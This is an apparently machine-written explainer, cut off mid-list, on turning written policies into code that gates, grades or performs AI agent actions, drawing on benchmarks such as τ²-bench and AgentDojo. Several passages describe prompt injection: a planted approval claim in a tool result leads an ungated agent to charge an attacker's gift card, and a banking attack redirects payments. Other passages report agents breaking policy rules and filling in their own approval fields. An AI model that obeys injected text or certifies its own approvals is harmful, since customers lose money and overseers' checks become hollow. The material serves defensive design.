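# Turning natural-language instructions into code that governs what an AI system does

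## How a written instruction becomes a running program

Natural-language-to-code translation uses a language model to turn an instruction in ordinary words into a program that a computer can run. A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text, including program code. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as a mapping, C = LLM(T), from a text description T to an executable program C. Much of the resulting code is ordinary software, but some of it governs what an AI system does.

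An online shop runs a refund assistant under a policy of three sentences:

> Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days. Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. Be courteous.

The second sentence follows an example that Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give of a typical business rule. The first two sentences fit into a few lines of Python:

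```python
def check_refund(order, amount, approval):
    if days_since(order.delivered_on) > 30:
        return "block: delivered more than 30 days ago"
    if amount > 50 and approval != "manager":
        return "block: needs a manager's approval"
    return "allow"
```

The third sentence has no counterpart here because the shop's database has a field for the delivery date but none for courtesy. Many real rules resemble the first two sentences, though. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the requirements they examined.

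The refund assistant is an agent, a language model that works in steps and can act on other software through tools. At each step it either writes to the customer or emits a tool call, a structured request to run a function, such as `issue_refund(order_id="W2890", amount=64)`. The shop's developers publish a tool schema for that function, which lists its name, its arguments and their allowed values. A schema check catches a refund request with no order number, but not one for something delivered last spring, because that request is correctly formatted.

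The written policy sets out in ordinary language what the agent may, must or must not do. The choice of which rules the tools enforce and which appear only in the policy is often arbitrary. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates businesses in which a tool returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The airline's baggage allowances, however, appear only in the policy, and the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

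### Three jobs for a program

A generated program can carry out the task. The shop asks for refunds on everything that arrived broken, and the model writes `for order in broken_orders: issue_refund(order.id, order.price)`, which then runs. This is an acting program, the kind that the robotics project Code as Policies made prominent in 2022. (Roboticists call any procedure that picks actions a "policy", so their "executable policy" is a program, while a shop's written policy is a document.)

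A program can also check actions that the agent proposes. The line `if amount > 50 and approval != "manager": block(call)` belongs to a gate, which allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the usual tool schemas and makes the usual tool calls, but it never writes or edits the rules. The surrounding software intercepts each call, looks up the relevant facts in the business's own records, and then allows or blocks it.

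The remaining job is grading. A scoring program reads the record of a finished run and returns a number, as in `score = 0 if refunded_without_approval(run) else 1`. Developers use the number to compare models or to train one. They can base both the gate and the scoring program on the same sentence about managers. A mistake affects a customer immediately if it is in the gate, but can shape how a model behaves later if it is in the scoring program.

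### Leaving the rule in words

The simplest alternative uses no code. The shop pastes its three sentences into the prompt, the text the model reads before the conversation starts, and relies on the model to follow them. A prompt can cover courtesy as easily as dates, and it avoids the errors that can occur when rules are translated into code.

Putting the policy in the prompt also fails often enough for a shop to notice. Hong and colleagues gave agents the full airline policy from *τ²-Bench* by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents broke at least one rule that code could have checked in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5, and for another 10% of the GPT-5 tasks the researchers could not tell. Stronger models clearly help, and neither of these is recent, but results still vary from run to run with newer models. On *E-Bench* (2026), a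 test of multi-step tool use, GPT-5.5 solved 82.97% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 57.59% all three times. Those figures measure task completion and not policy compliance directly, but a shop that relies on the prompt needs the same kind of consistency.

Another option is to have a second model judge each proposed tool call before it runs. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model in this role. Such a model can weigh tone and intent, which `check_refund` cannot, but it adds a model call to every decision and makes errors of its own.

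*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a company preprint, compares code with model-based checks on speed and accuracy. An existing model-based verifier, which they rebuilt, lengthened the average simulation by 74%, while their compiled gate takes microseconds per decision. In a separate audit, they compared a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a hand-written rule checker on calls that change a record. The two disagreed on 77 calls. In 30 of these, the judge got a fact wrong that the transcript settles. For instance, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The checker was wrong in 3, and one case remained unresolved. The other 43, more than half, were disagreements about interpretation, mostly about whether a customer's single "yes" covers one change or a whole announced batch. Code is therefore better for checking dates and sums, but executing a rule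 exactly does not settle what the policy means.

Code checks do not always outperform model-based ones. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) compares a set of published code guards with a GPT 5.4 verifier that reads the whole conversation. On the airline tasks, the verifier did slightly better on requests the agent should refuse (1.000 against 0.969) and much better on changes the agent should make (0.442 against 0.212). Kang and colleagues have a stake in this result because they are proposing a model-based verifier, but it is enough to rule out the claim that code is always better.

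### What the code is supposed to buy

The case for code rests on five claimed benefits. They are separate claims, and a program can deliver one while lacking another.

1. The result is the same each time. Given the same order, amount and approval, `check_refund` returns the same answer on its thousandth run as on its first. Programmers call this deterministic.
2. People can read the rule before anyone uses it. A manager can find `amount > 50` and object to it; nobody can open a neural network and look up what it will do with a $64 refund. Yu and colleagues keep the exact policy sentence beside each compiled rule, so that a reader can compare the two.
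3. Developers can test it. They can feed in orders delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago, or replay the rules over old conversations, without calling a model at all.
4. The rules have versions. Yu and colleagues revised their banking policy once during development and released both texts with a note of what had changed. A shop can likewise establish which rule was in force on the day of a disputed refund.
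5. Enforcement happens outside the model. The gate runs whether or not the model has remembered the policy, understood it or been talked out of it.

Prompt injection redirects an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in a web page, email or file that a tool later brings to the agent.

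Sankar and colleagues work through a retail case in which an agent is arranging an exchange when a tool returns text containing a planted claim that the customer has already approved. Without a gate, the agent charges the price difference to the attacker's gift card and never asks the customer. The gate stops that charge, since the gift card doesn't belong to the customer's account and nobody has confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms, and the gate lets the new call through. The planted claim has no effect on the gate because it accepts confirmations only from its own trusted record.

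### Running correctly and translating correctly

All five benefits are properties of the program, and none of them guarantees that it has the same meaning as the instruction. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for code as executable and inspectable, but they also note that human intent is not code and that code makes only selected aspects of it executable.

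If the translating model writes `<` instead of `>` in the first rule of `check_refund`, the program still runs, gives the same answer every time and keeps a tidy log, but it blocks refunds on recent orders and allows them on old ones. A reviewer might spot that. The second rule raises a subtler issue because it checks each refund separately, so an agent can split $90 into two refunds of $45 and never need a manager. The policy doesn't specify whether the shop meant to allow this. An order still in the post has no delivery date, so the first comparison produces an error, and the policy doesn't specify whether an error counts as yes or no. A cautious developer makes the gate fail closed, which means it blocks the action when information is missing or something breaks.

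Mathematical proof also leaves a gap between the written policy and the code. Sankar and colleagues write their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Their gate allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and nothing raises an error. They prove that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. This guarantee holds only if the records are accurate and no consequential call can bypass the gate. It covers only the Lean rules, which a model helped draft from the English policy and people corrected by hand.

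In their tests of five small Qwen models on τ²-bench, at least 33 tool calls that the Lean rules forbid went through without the gate, and none went through with it. A model judging the conversations against the English policy flagged 9.7% of them without the gate and 5.6% with it. Some of the remaining flags are probably the judge's errors, but the judge was also checking clauses that the gate does not contain, because the Lean rules encode only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

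A bad translation can cause false blocks, where the system refuses an action that the written policy permits, and missed violations, where it allows an action that the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues found false blocks with a telephone company's rule to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled version prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. When replayed on conversations that had ended well, it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. In the retail tasks, the same system missed 40 violations among 582 changes. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself.

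An evaluation of a gate needs to count both missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, because a gate that blocks everything misses no violations. The code guards that Kang and colleagues tested raised the success rate from 0.865 to 0.969 on tasks that call for a refusal, but lowered it from 0.433 to 0.212 on tasks that call for a permitted change. Sankar and colleagues report larger changes on DTap, a benchmark of injection attacks. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the drop in task completion occurred because the agent had no permission to change anything in that test.

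### Two benchmarks

Much of the evidence about gates comes from two test suites, and each has blind spots that affect what a score can prove.

τ²-bench measures whether a customer-service agent finishes the job under a written policy. It grew out of the τ-bench of Yao and colleagues, which supplied the retail and airline settings. Each setting has a database, tools that read or change it and a policy document, and a second language model plays the customer. Barres and colleagues added a telecom setting in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as switching off airplane mode on a mock phone, so the agent must guide someone else's actions. Their version has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. Scoring in retail and airline rests mainly on whether the final database matches the one correct outcome; telecom tasks check conditions such as whether the phone has service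 again.

The benchmark's distinctive measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark averages this over tasks. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 3/6 or 0.5, and pass^4 is zero. The more familiar pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and for the same results pass@2 is 1. The stricter measure is the relevant one for a refund desk, because success in other runs doesn't help a customer whose case goes wrong.

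The choice of k can reverse a comparison between two setups on pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k attempts. With the policy only in the prompt, the GPT 5.4 agent of Kang and colleagues scored 0.640 on airline tasks at pass^1 and 0.460 at pass^4. With code guards, it succeeded less often on average (0.575) but was more likely to succeed in all four attempts (0.520).

These scores have two weaknesses. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. A run can also pass while breaking the policy, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge with the example of an agent that processes a return without asking for confirmation. Yu and colleagues found violations in 52 of 239 successful retail runs without a gate. Most of those were second changes made on a single "yes", so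 a looser reading of the confirmation rule sharply lowers the count.

AgentDojo measures what happens when someone attacks the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues built four environments (office work, Slack, travel and banking) with 97 ordinary tasks, and paired each task with every attacker goal for its environment to make 629 test cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The suite reports benign utility, the share of tasks solved without an attack; utility under attack, the share solved correctly despite one; and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues score all three with ordinary code that inspects the final state, rather than with a model, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a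 model acting as judge.

AgentDojo has no written policy, so anyone testing translated rules on it must first write the text to be translated. Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each environment. On banking, their gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but benign utility fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Some of that loss comes from legitimate payments that the policy blocks, such as the bill in the text file. The policy lets the agent pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before. This blocks payments to the attacker, but also to the company that sent the bill, because its account number appears only in the file.

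## Which instructions can be turned into code

A shop that wants a gate for its refund assistant should decide which parts of its policy belong in the gate before asking a language model to write the code. A model given the whole policy will usually write code for every sentence, including "be courteous".

The first step is to split the policy into single requirements, each of which the agent can keep or break separately. Someone then asks three questions about each one:

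1. Does the policy define the terms well enough that two careful readers would give the same answer in the same case?
2. Can the system observe the facts it needs, in a record that the agent cannot write to?
3. Does the requirement concern an action, such as paying a refund, or only the wording of a message?

| Requirement | Terms | Facts | Concerns | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order has arrived | Clear | Delivery record | Action | Code |
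| It arrived in the last 30 days | Clear, once someone decides whether day 30 counts | Delivery date | Action | Code |
| A manager has approved any refund above $50 | Unclear whether $50 means each refund or each order | Visible only if managers record approvals | Action | Code, after the shop settles both points |
| The assistant is courteous | Undefined | Message text only | Wording | The model |

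The policy's first sentence contains two requirements, and separating them handles a case that made `check_refund` fail. If an order hasn't arrived because it is still in the post, the gate can block the refund before comparing any dates.

The manager rule is harder to turn into code than it looks. `check_refund` takes `approval` as an argument, and if the agent fills it in, the gate checks only the agent's claim. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes the same problem in a rule about a field called `customer_consent_logged`. The rule looks like a database lookup, but the agent writes the field. To prevent this, the shop needs a list of approvals that only managers can edit. If managers approve refunds out loud, no program can check the rule until they start writing approvals down.

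The shop leaves courtesy to the model, because an assistant can be rude without using any swear words that code could scan for. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule that exists only in a prompt a "Pretty Please" request, and recommends hard enforcement wherever the policy's definition supports it. There are also options between code and a bare prompt. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, sends rules that need interpretation to a model-based checker. It keeps a clear rule as guidance if it cannot validate a check for that rule, and leaves a rule inactive while its meaning is ambiguous.

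Splitting an instruction matters most when one sentence mixes arithmetic with judgment. In an example from Rhodes, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare two timestamps, but whether a conflict is "material" is a judgment. If code handles the whole sentence, the check may clear any disclosure that mentions a conflict at all, while using a model for everything means paying for a model call to compare two dates. For Rhodes, one person sorted 53 whole rules from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, and found that a fixed check could settle only 20. When a model split FINRA and EU AI Act text into 231 separate conditions, 153 were classed as checkable, although a model also assigned those labels.

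Language models can also do this sorting, but less reliably when the cases aren't obvious. Rhodes showed four models one condition at a time and asked whether a fixed check could settle it. On obvious cases, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On rules from a working credit agent, all four models leaned towards code, calling between 29% and 71% of the judgment conditions checkable. This is more dangerous than the opposite error, because nobody looks again at a rule that already has a check. More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on regulatory text, but they were right on only 57.7% of the 71 conditions where this produced new agreement.

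The percentages are rough because the models include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are old, and the credit rules contain only 24 judgment conditions. Still, a shop with three sentences of policy can avoid the problem by having a person sort them.

### How much of a policy passes

The claim that code could enforce 74% of requirements comes from the second of three studies by Hong and colleagues. Their first study reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of tool-using agents, to see whether researchers who test agents write down checkable requirements. Of these benchmarks, 49 gave the agent no policy, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". Together these make up 85% of the benchmarks. In AgentHarm, for instance, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport but is never told that safety comes before the user's request. Seven benchmarks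 stated verifiable rules, though two of them did so only for particular tasks. The remaining five of the 80 were too unclear to classify.

Hong and colleagues also tried to write the missing policies and found that the benchmarks' answers conflicted. In one task from a sales benchmark, the agent should refuse to say whether a lead is qualified because the information is private, but in another task it should answer a nearly identical question.

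The second study classified requirements by hand in three settings: τ²-bench, the in-car voice assistant of CAR-bench, and MedAgentBench, where an agent works with electronic medical records. MedAgentBench had no policy, so the researchers used GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis to produce 88 requirements. They then excluded sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on. Code could enforce 42 of the remaining 51 requirements in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench. These rates ranged from 60% to 94%. The pooled rate was 74%, or 86% without the machine-written medical policy.

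A requirement counted as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could handle it. The examples that Hong and colleagues give come from an airline assistant:

- API validation compares a tool call with the records. Before `cancel_ticket` runs, it confirms that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.
- A schema constraint rejects any output that is neither a correctly formed tool call nor a message to the user.
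- Temporal logic controls the order of events, for example by blocking every other tool until `authenticate_user` has succeeded.
- Information-flow control restricts where data can travel, and so keeps other passengers' details away from the agent.
- User confirmation has ordinary software ask the customer to confirm a cancellation, so that the rule does not depend on the model remembering to ask.
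- A response template shows a fixed cancellation summary in place of one that the model composes.

API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Simple checks are enough for 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups: tone and persona, bans on made-up information, steps the agent must follow in order, and rules that need common sense. Most of them concern the conversation, which leaves little trace in a tool call. In τ²-bench, for example, the agent must collect the user's details before the trip details. That rule is precise, but the agent asks for both in free text. Developers could enforce it by splitting the booking between two agents that work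 in sequence, but they would have to redesign the system.

A requirement can also count as "enforceable" even if no one has written the check for it. Of the 34 medical requirements in that category, Hong and colleagues implemented 23, and the benchmark already contained one more. The other ten needed knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

The third study ran agents with and without the checks, with the full policy in the prompt both times. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 21% of CAR-bench tasks, 23% of ordinary MedAgentBench tasks, and 62% of 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. With the checks, all three figures were necessarily zero, because the study defines a violation as a call that the checks would reject. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on a model as judge, provides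 more independent evidence. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the checks.

With the checks, task success rose from 0.59 to 0.72 on CAR-bench and from 0.59 to 0.67 on MedAgentBench. It also rose on τ²-bench, from 0.36 to 0.48 with GPT-4o and from 0.68 to 0.70 with GPT-5, but those gains could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents benefit because the error returned for a blocked call shows which rule it broke, so the agent can try something else. The benefit probably depends on how well the checks fit the policy, since the code guards that Kang and colleagues tested lowered task success.

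A researcher wrote each check by hand and tried it on the benchmark data. The three studies therefore show what code can enforce, but not how much of it a language model could translate correctly. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) tests such translation on the medical policy.

### Agents without a fixed job

The 74% figure comes entirely from requirements for agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, and none included verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. This makes some sense, since it is much easier to list what an airline assistant must never do than to write such a list for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

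Developers write instructions for coding agents in files called CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which can be used to test how far the figure carries over. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and measured what share of their security rules match a control built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share was 4.4% under a strict standard, which requires the control to cover the whole rule, and 16.6% under a model classifier's looser count. "Never run npm publish" has a match because a developer can block that command, which releases a software package. A rule that allows the command only for a planned release has no match, because the setting cannot distinguish a planned release from any other. "Never commit secrets" also has no match, because the controls can inspect commands and file paths but not the content of a commit.

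The 4.4% and 74% figures aren't directly comparable because Yan counted only settings that need no programming, while Hong and colleagues counted anything a programmer could reasonably build. For example, a secret scanner would cover much of the rule about commits.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow a project's policies, provides contrary evidence. Claude Opus 5 wrote a checker for every one of the 823 mandatory rules in the benchmark's scope. The researchers deliberately excluded another 166 rules worded only as what contributors "should" do. However, these checkers grade an agent's work, which is easier than deciding whether to let a command run. The count also doesn't show whether the checkers are correct.

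Vague language does not seem to be the main obstacle for coding agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, used models to label instruction files from popular GitHub projects and found that only 3.5% of directives were vague. The rules without a match in Yan's study mostly lack one because the control has no access to the content, the state of another system or the reason for a command. A refund desk may have a single tool that pays out money, but a coding agent with a command line can delete the same file in many ways. The 74% is therefore a reasonable starting guess for another help desk, but there is little reason to expect it for a general-purpose agent.

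### When a vague word becomes a number

Suppose the shop adds a fourth sentence to its policy: "Show some flexibility to loyal customers." A model that has to put this into the gate might write:

```python
limit = 45 if customer.orders >= 10 else 30
```

The numbers 45 and 10 aren't in the policy. The model picked them, and in doing so made one judgment for every customer. The line of code runs the same way every time and anyone can read it, but it gives no flexibility to a customer with nine orders and a hospital stay, while someone who has bought ten items and returned nine gets an extra two weeks. A manager who reads the code a year later may well assume that somebody at the company chose the numbers.

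In τ²-bench, the agent must not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could make this rule enforceable by blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply "exactly matches the word 'compensation'". A passenger who writes "what will you pay me for this delay?" has asked explicitly but would fail the check. Hong and colleagues treat such rewording as an engineering trade-off, whereas *TellOnce* requires a check to keep the rule's meaning, scope and exceptions, even if a different rule would be easier to verify.

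Lawmakers often leave words open to interpretation on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" are hard to formalize by design, so that courts can respond to context and changing norms. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, describes German rules that set minimum volumes for hospitals. Whether a hospital below the minimum is still entitled can depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts". In the decisions Bae examined, the entitled share of these hospitals rose from 34% to 64%. A program that only compared volumes with the minimum would have refused every hospital below it.

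Asking a stronger model for the right cutoff doesn't solve this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model what a contested term means assumes there is one correct answer. People face the same difficulty. Bae cites an experiment in which legally trained coders coded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on its key terms.

A threshold can still be the right choice if someone with authority sets it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations through rulemaking and published guidance, and how the documents from that process help courts interpret those regulations. Similarly, a manager at the shop could choose 45 days and ten orders as thresholds and write both into the policy before anyone writes code.

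### AI governance documents as a test

Laws and standards for AI contain many open-ended terms. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that translates such documents into rules. The pipeline reads a document paragraph by paragraph and uses a language model to extract individual rules. It stores each rule in a record with fixed fields for whom the rule covers, its conditions and exceptions, what it requires, and what evidence would show compliance. Further model calls check for errors and repair them. The pipeline then merges duplicates, and a model labels a rule testable if an objective pass-or-fail check exists for it.

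| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs | Passages found | Field similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 rules | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 rules | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 rules | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 rules | 0.75 | 0.30 |

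"Testable" is used loosely here, since the evidence may be a configuration file or a signed statement. For a program that sees only an AI system's inputs and outputs, the relevant column is the one for inputs and outputs, and the EU AI Act has no rules in that column.

The last two columns compare the pipeline with human annotators. The pipeline found between 55% and 76% of the passages in which people had identified a rule. Field similarity measures how closely the contents of the records matched, on a scale from 0 to 1, and is scored mostly by a model. It never rose above 0.30. In a separate run with GPT-5-mini, the pipeline found 94% of the passages, but field similarity was still only 0.39. Datla and colleagues' claim that their rules closely match human baselines is fair for finding the passages but not for filling in the fields. The annotators also disagreed with each other, more about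 whom a rule covers than about whether a passage contains one.

Some of the pipeline's errors change what a rule requires. It drops qualifiers, assigns rules to the wrong party when the text relies on a cross-reference, and confuses "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn a permission into a duty. It can also lose a requirement when it merges apparent duplicates. The pipeline extracted two rules from Article 10 of the EU AI Act, one to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and another to give the reasons in the records of processing activities. It merged them into a single obligation, although a provider could document its reasons somewhere else and so meet only one of them.

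The resulting rules are also less executable than the paper's title suggests, because the conditions and requirements remain English sentences inside a structured record. Someone still has to write code for them or have a model evaluate them at run time. They do make a cheap first draft. Generating them for four documents costs about $20, whereas an experienced annotator spends five to eight minutes on each rule. When Datla and colleagues turned three HIPAA rules into filters on an assistant's output, the violation rate on 60 prompts fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a model.

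A reviewer can correct a rule that a model extracted badly, but may never notice that a rule is missing. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models extract security rules from companies' internal design documents and compared them with rules that security engineers had written. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules for a human-resources application and 19.4% for a security operations centre. Newer models would probably find more, but any rule the extraction misses won't be turned into a check or added to the list of rules left to the model.

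## Programs that carry out the task

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a language model can write programs that carry out a robot's task. Models could already plan a task in words, with steps such as "pick up the can" and "move it a bit right", but the robot needed a ready-made skill for each step. In *Code as Policies*, the model writes code for the missing movements, using functions the robot already has.

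The prompt begins with import lines that name those functions, such as `get_pos`, which finds an object's position with a camera and an object detector, and `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and places it on another. Examples follow, each a command written as a Python comment with its code underneath. The new command comes last, as another comment, and the model continues the text with code.

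Suppose the command is "stack the cups on the empty tray", a variation on an example from the paper. The model might write:

```python
# stack the cups on the empty tray.
tray = parse_obj('empty tray')
cups = parse_obj('cups')
stack_in_order([tray] + cups)
```

Nobody has written `stack_in_order`. The software around the model searches the generated program for functions that don't exist yet and asks the model to write them, mostly from their names and arguments:

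```python
def stack_in_order(names):
    for i in range(len(names) - 1):
        put_first_on_second(names[i + 1], names[i])
```

If the new function calls another undefined one, the software requests that too, until every function called is defined. It rejects code with certain risky constructions and runs all other code. With a blue tray, a red cup and a green cup on the table, the robot puts the red cup on the tray and then the green cup on the red cup.

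Part of the program's behavior is decided at run time, when `parse_obj` calls the language model again to determine which detected objects count as "cups". The model also has to make up numbers. After an example in which "toward the left" meant a shift of 0.3, it moved a block "a bit to the right" by 0.1. A made-up number is harmless with a toy block, but the model does the same thing when it decides how many extra days a loyal customer gets.

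The results are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of 37 small robotics programming problems when it could call functions and define them later, and 81% when it had to write everything at once. In a simulator, the generated programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks with unfamiliar instructions and objects, against 64% for a model that planned in words. CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none of these tasks, but it was better than the generated programs at precise placement in tasks it had trained on, by 97% to 89%. Liang and colleagues gave no success rates for their real robots. They noted that their system treats every command as feasible, and that they could not tell in advance whether a program would be correct.

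### Robot programs in 2026

*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects published success rates on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and drawers. The lowest rate is 23.2%. HarnessPAI, which directs a separately trained robot-control model, scored highest, at 96.5%, and OpenRUA, which uses Claude Opus 5, reached 91.8%. The systems used different models, numbers of attempts and rules, so the figures give only a rough idea of the field.

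The experiment in *RegHarness* is better controlled. It starts from RATs, an existing team of agents that writes a complete robot program, runs it, and writes another if the program fails, up to six times. In 86% of the retries that followed a diagnosed failure, the new program also changed code outside the failed step, which could break steps that had worked.

RegHarness tests one step at a time, and before each test it resets the simulated scene and replays the steps it has already accepted. It accepts a step only if a verifier passes it and an auditor, a language model that follows the whole trial, approves it. Fixed rules then determine whether the system keeps the step, retries it, makes a new plan or stops. Between runs, Claude Opus 5.5 studied the logs of failed trials and proposed repairs to the library of functions that the robot programs call. Each repair stayed off until the researchers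 enabled it, and in one round they enabled 41 of 55.

Liu and colleagues ran each version on the same 180 trials, made up of 60 tasks with three starting arrangements each. All versions used the same low-cost model to write the programs.

| How the system runs programs | Original library | Repaired library |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programs, up to six attempts | 71 solved | 135 solved |
| One step at a time, with audits | 105 solved | 158 solved |

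Repairing the library helped more than supervising each step. The researchers had debugged the system on one of the three starting arrangements, which probably inflates the repaired library's results. On the 120 trials with the other two arrangements, the full system still solved 104, compared with 49 for RATs.

RATs has its own step-by-step mode, which also resets the scene and replays earlier steps, but it solved only 46 of the 180. After a step fails four times, this mode keeps it and moves on. Of the steps it kept, 46% had never passed the verifier.

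The auditor reads each draft of the code before it runs and can accept, reject or rewrite it. Over 300 trials, it rewrote 48.5% of drafts. Liu and colleagues did not test the system with only the auditor removed, so it is unknown how many of those rewrites were improvements. The auditor also checks again after each test, and its successes there are clearer. It held back 135 of the 3,400 steps that the verifier had passed, including one in which the robot had gripped the wrong bowl.

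In another trial, the robot had to fetch tomato sauce. The first plan found no object with that label and carried out all eight steps with a bottle instead. Each step met its goal, so the system accepted them all. A final audit traced the failure to the choice of object, and the next plan picked up the can. But the audit ran only because the benchmark had reported that the task was incomplete. Every version in the comparison relied on that success check during its trials, but a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have one.

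The supervision also introduced errors. The auditor runs on the same model that writes the code, and its rewrite seems to have caused two of the 75 failures with the original library. In three more, a check for whether the gripper was holding something rejected a good grasp. For 45.8% of its verdicts on RegHarness, the verifier judged a step from camera images without the code, mostly because a closing parenthesis in the step's description stopped the software from finding the code.

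On a real robot arm, RegHarness completed 28 of 45 trials and RATs completed 21, a difference that could be due to chance. In the simulator, RegHarness cost about $0.32 per trial and took 66 minutes, while RATs cost $0.23 per trial and took 50 minutes.

### From robots to software agents

In 2024, Xingyao Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to software agents with CodeAct. An agent usually makes one tool call at a time, but in CodeAct each action is Python code that can contain several calls, loops and conditions. They reported success rates up to 20% higher than with actions written as text or in JSON, the structured format common for tool calls. In 2025 and 2026, letting a model call tools from inside a program became established practice.

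Suppose a delivery van crashes and the refund assistant has to refund 40 broken orders. With single calls, the model has to produce 40 refund requests in a row, and each result goes back into its prompt. It can instead write a program that issues all 40 refunds in one loop.

The loop uses less compute because the model runs only once. It is also less likely to miss orders, because a `for` loop doesn't stop early when the conversation grows long. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) reports that models told to do something for every item in a set usually do it for only some of them, though it gives no figures.

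The safety comparison depends on where the shop puts its gate. A gate that receives only a request to run Python has no refund to check, so it has to sit inside `issue_refund`, where it can inspect every refund the program requests. Even then, if the gate blocks the 17th refund, the first 16 customers already have their money, and the program may crash before it reaches the rest. An agent that makes single calls would read the error and could ask a manager for approval. A program does this only if the model wrote code for it in advance or the software returns the error to the model. The shop could instead have the program list all 40 refunds, then check the list before paying anyone.

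Fixing the steps in advance can also limit what injected text can change, as long as the model doesn't rewrite the program after reading that text.

### Code that learns the rules of a game

A model can also write and improve code by trial and error. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) tried this with games in *AutoHarness*. They started from a chess competition in which 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. Programmers often prevent such failures by writing a harness, the software around a model that connects it to a task. Lou and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own harness.

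The model receives a description of the game and writes two functions. `propose_action` suggests a legal move for a given board, and `is_legal_action` says whether a particular move is legal. It then improves them in rounds:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 moves. A run stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
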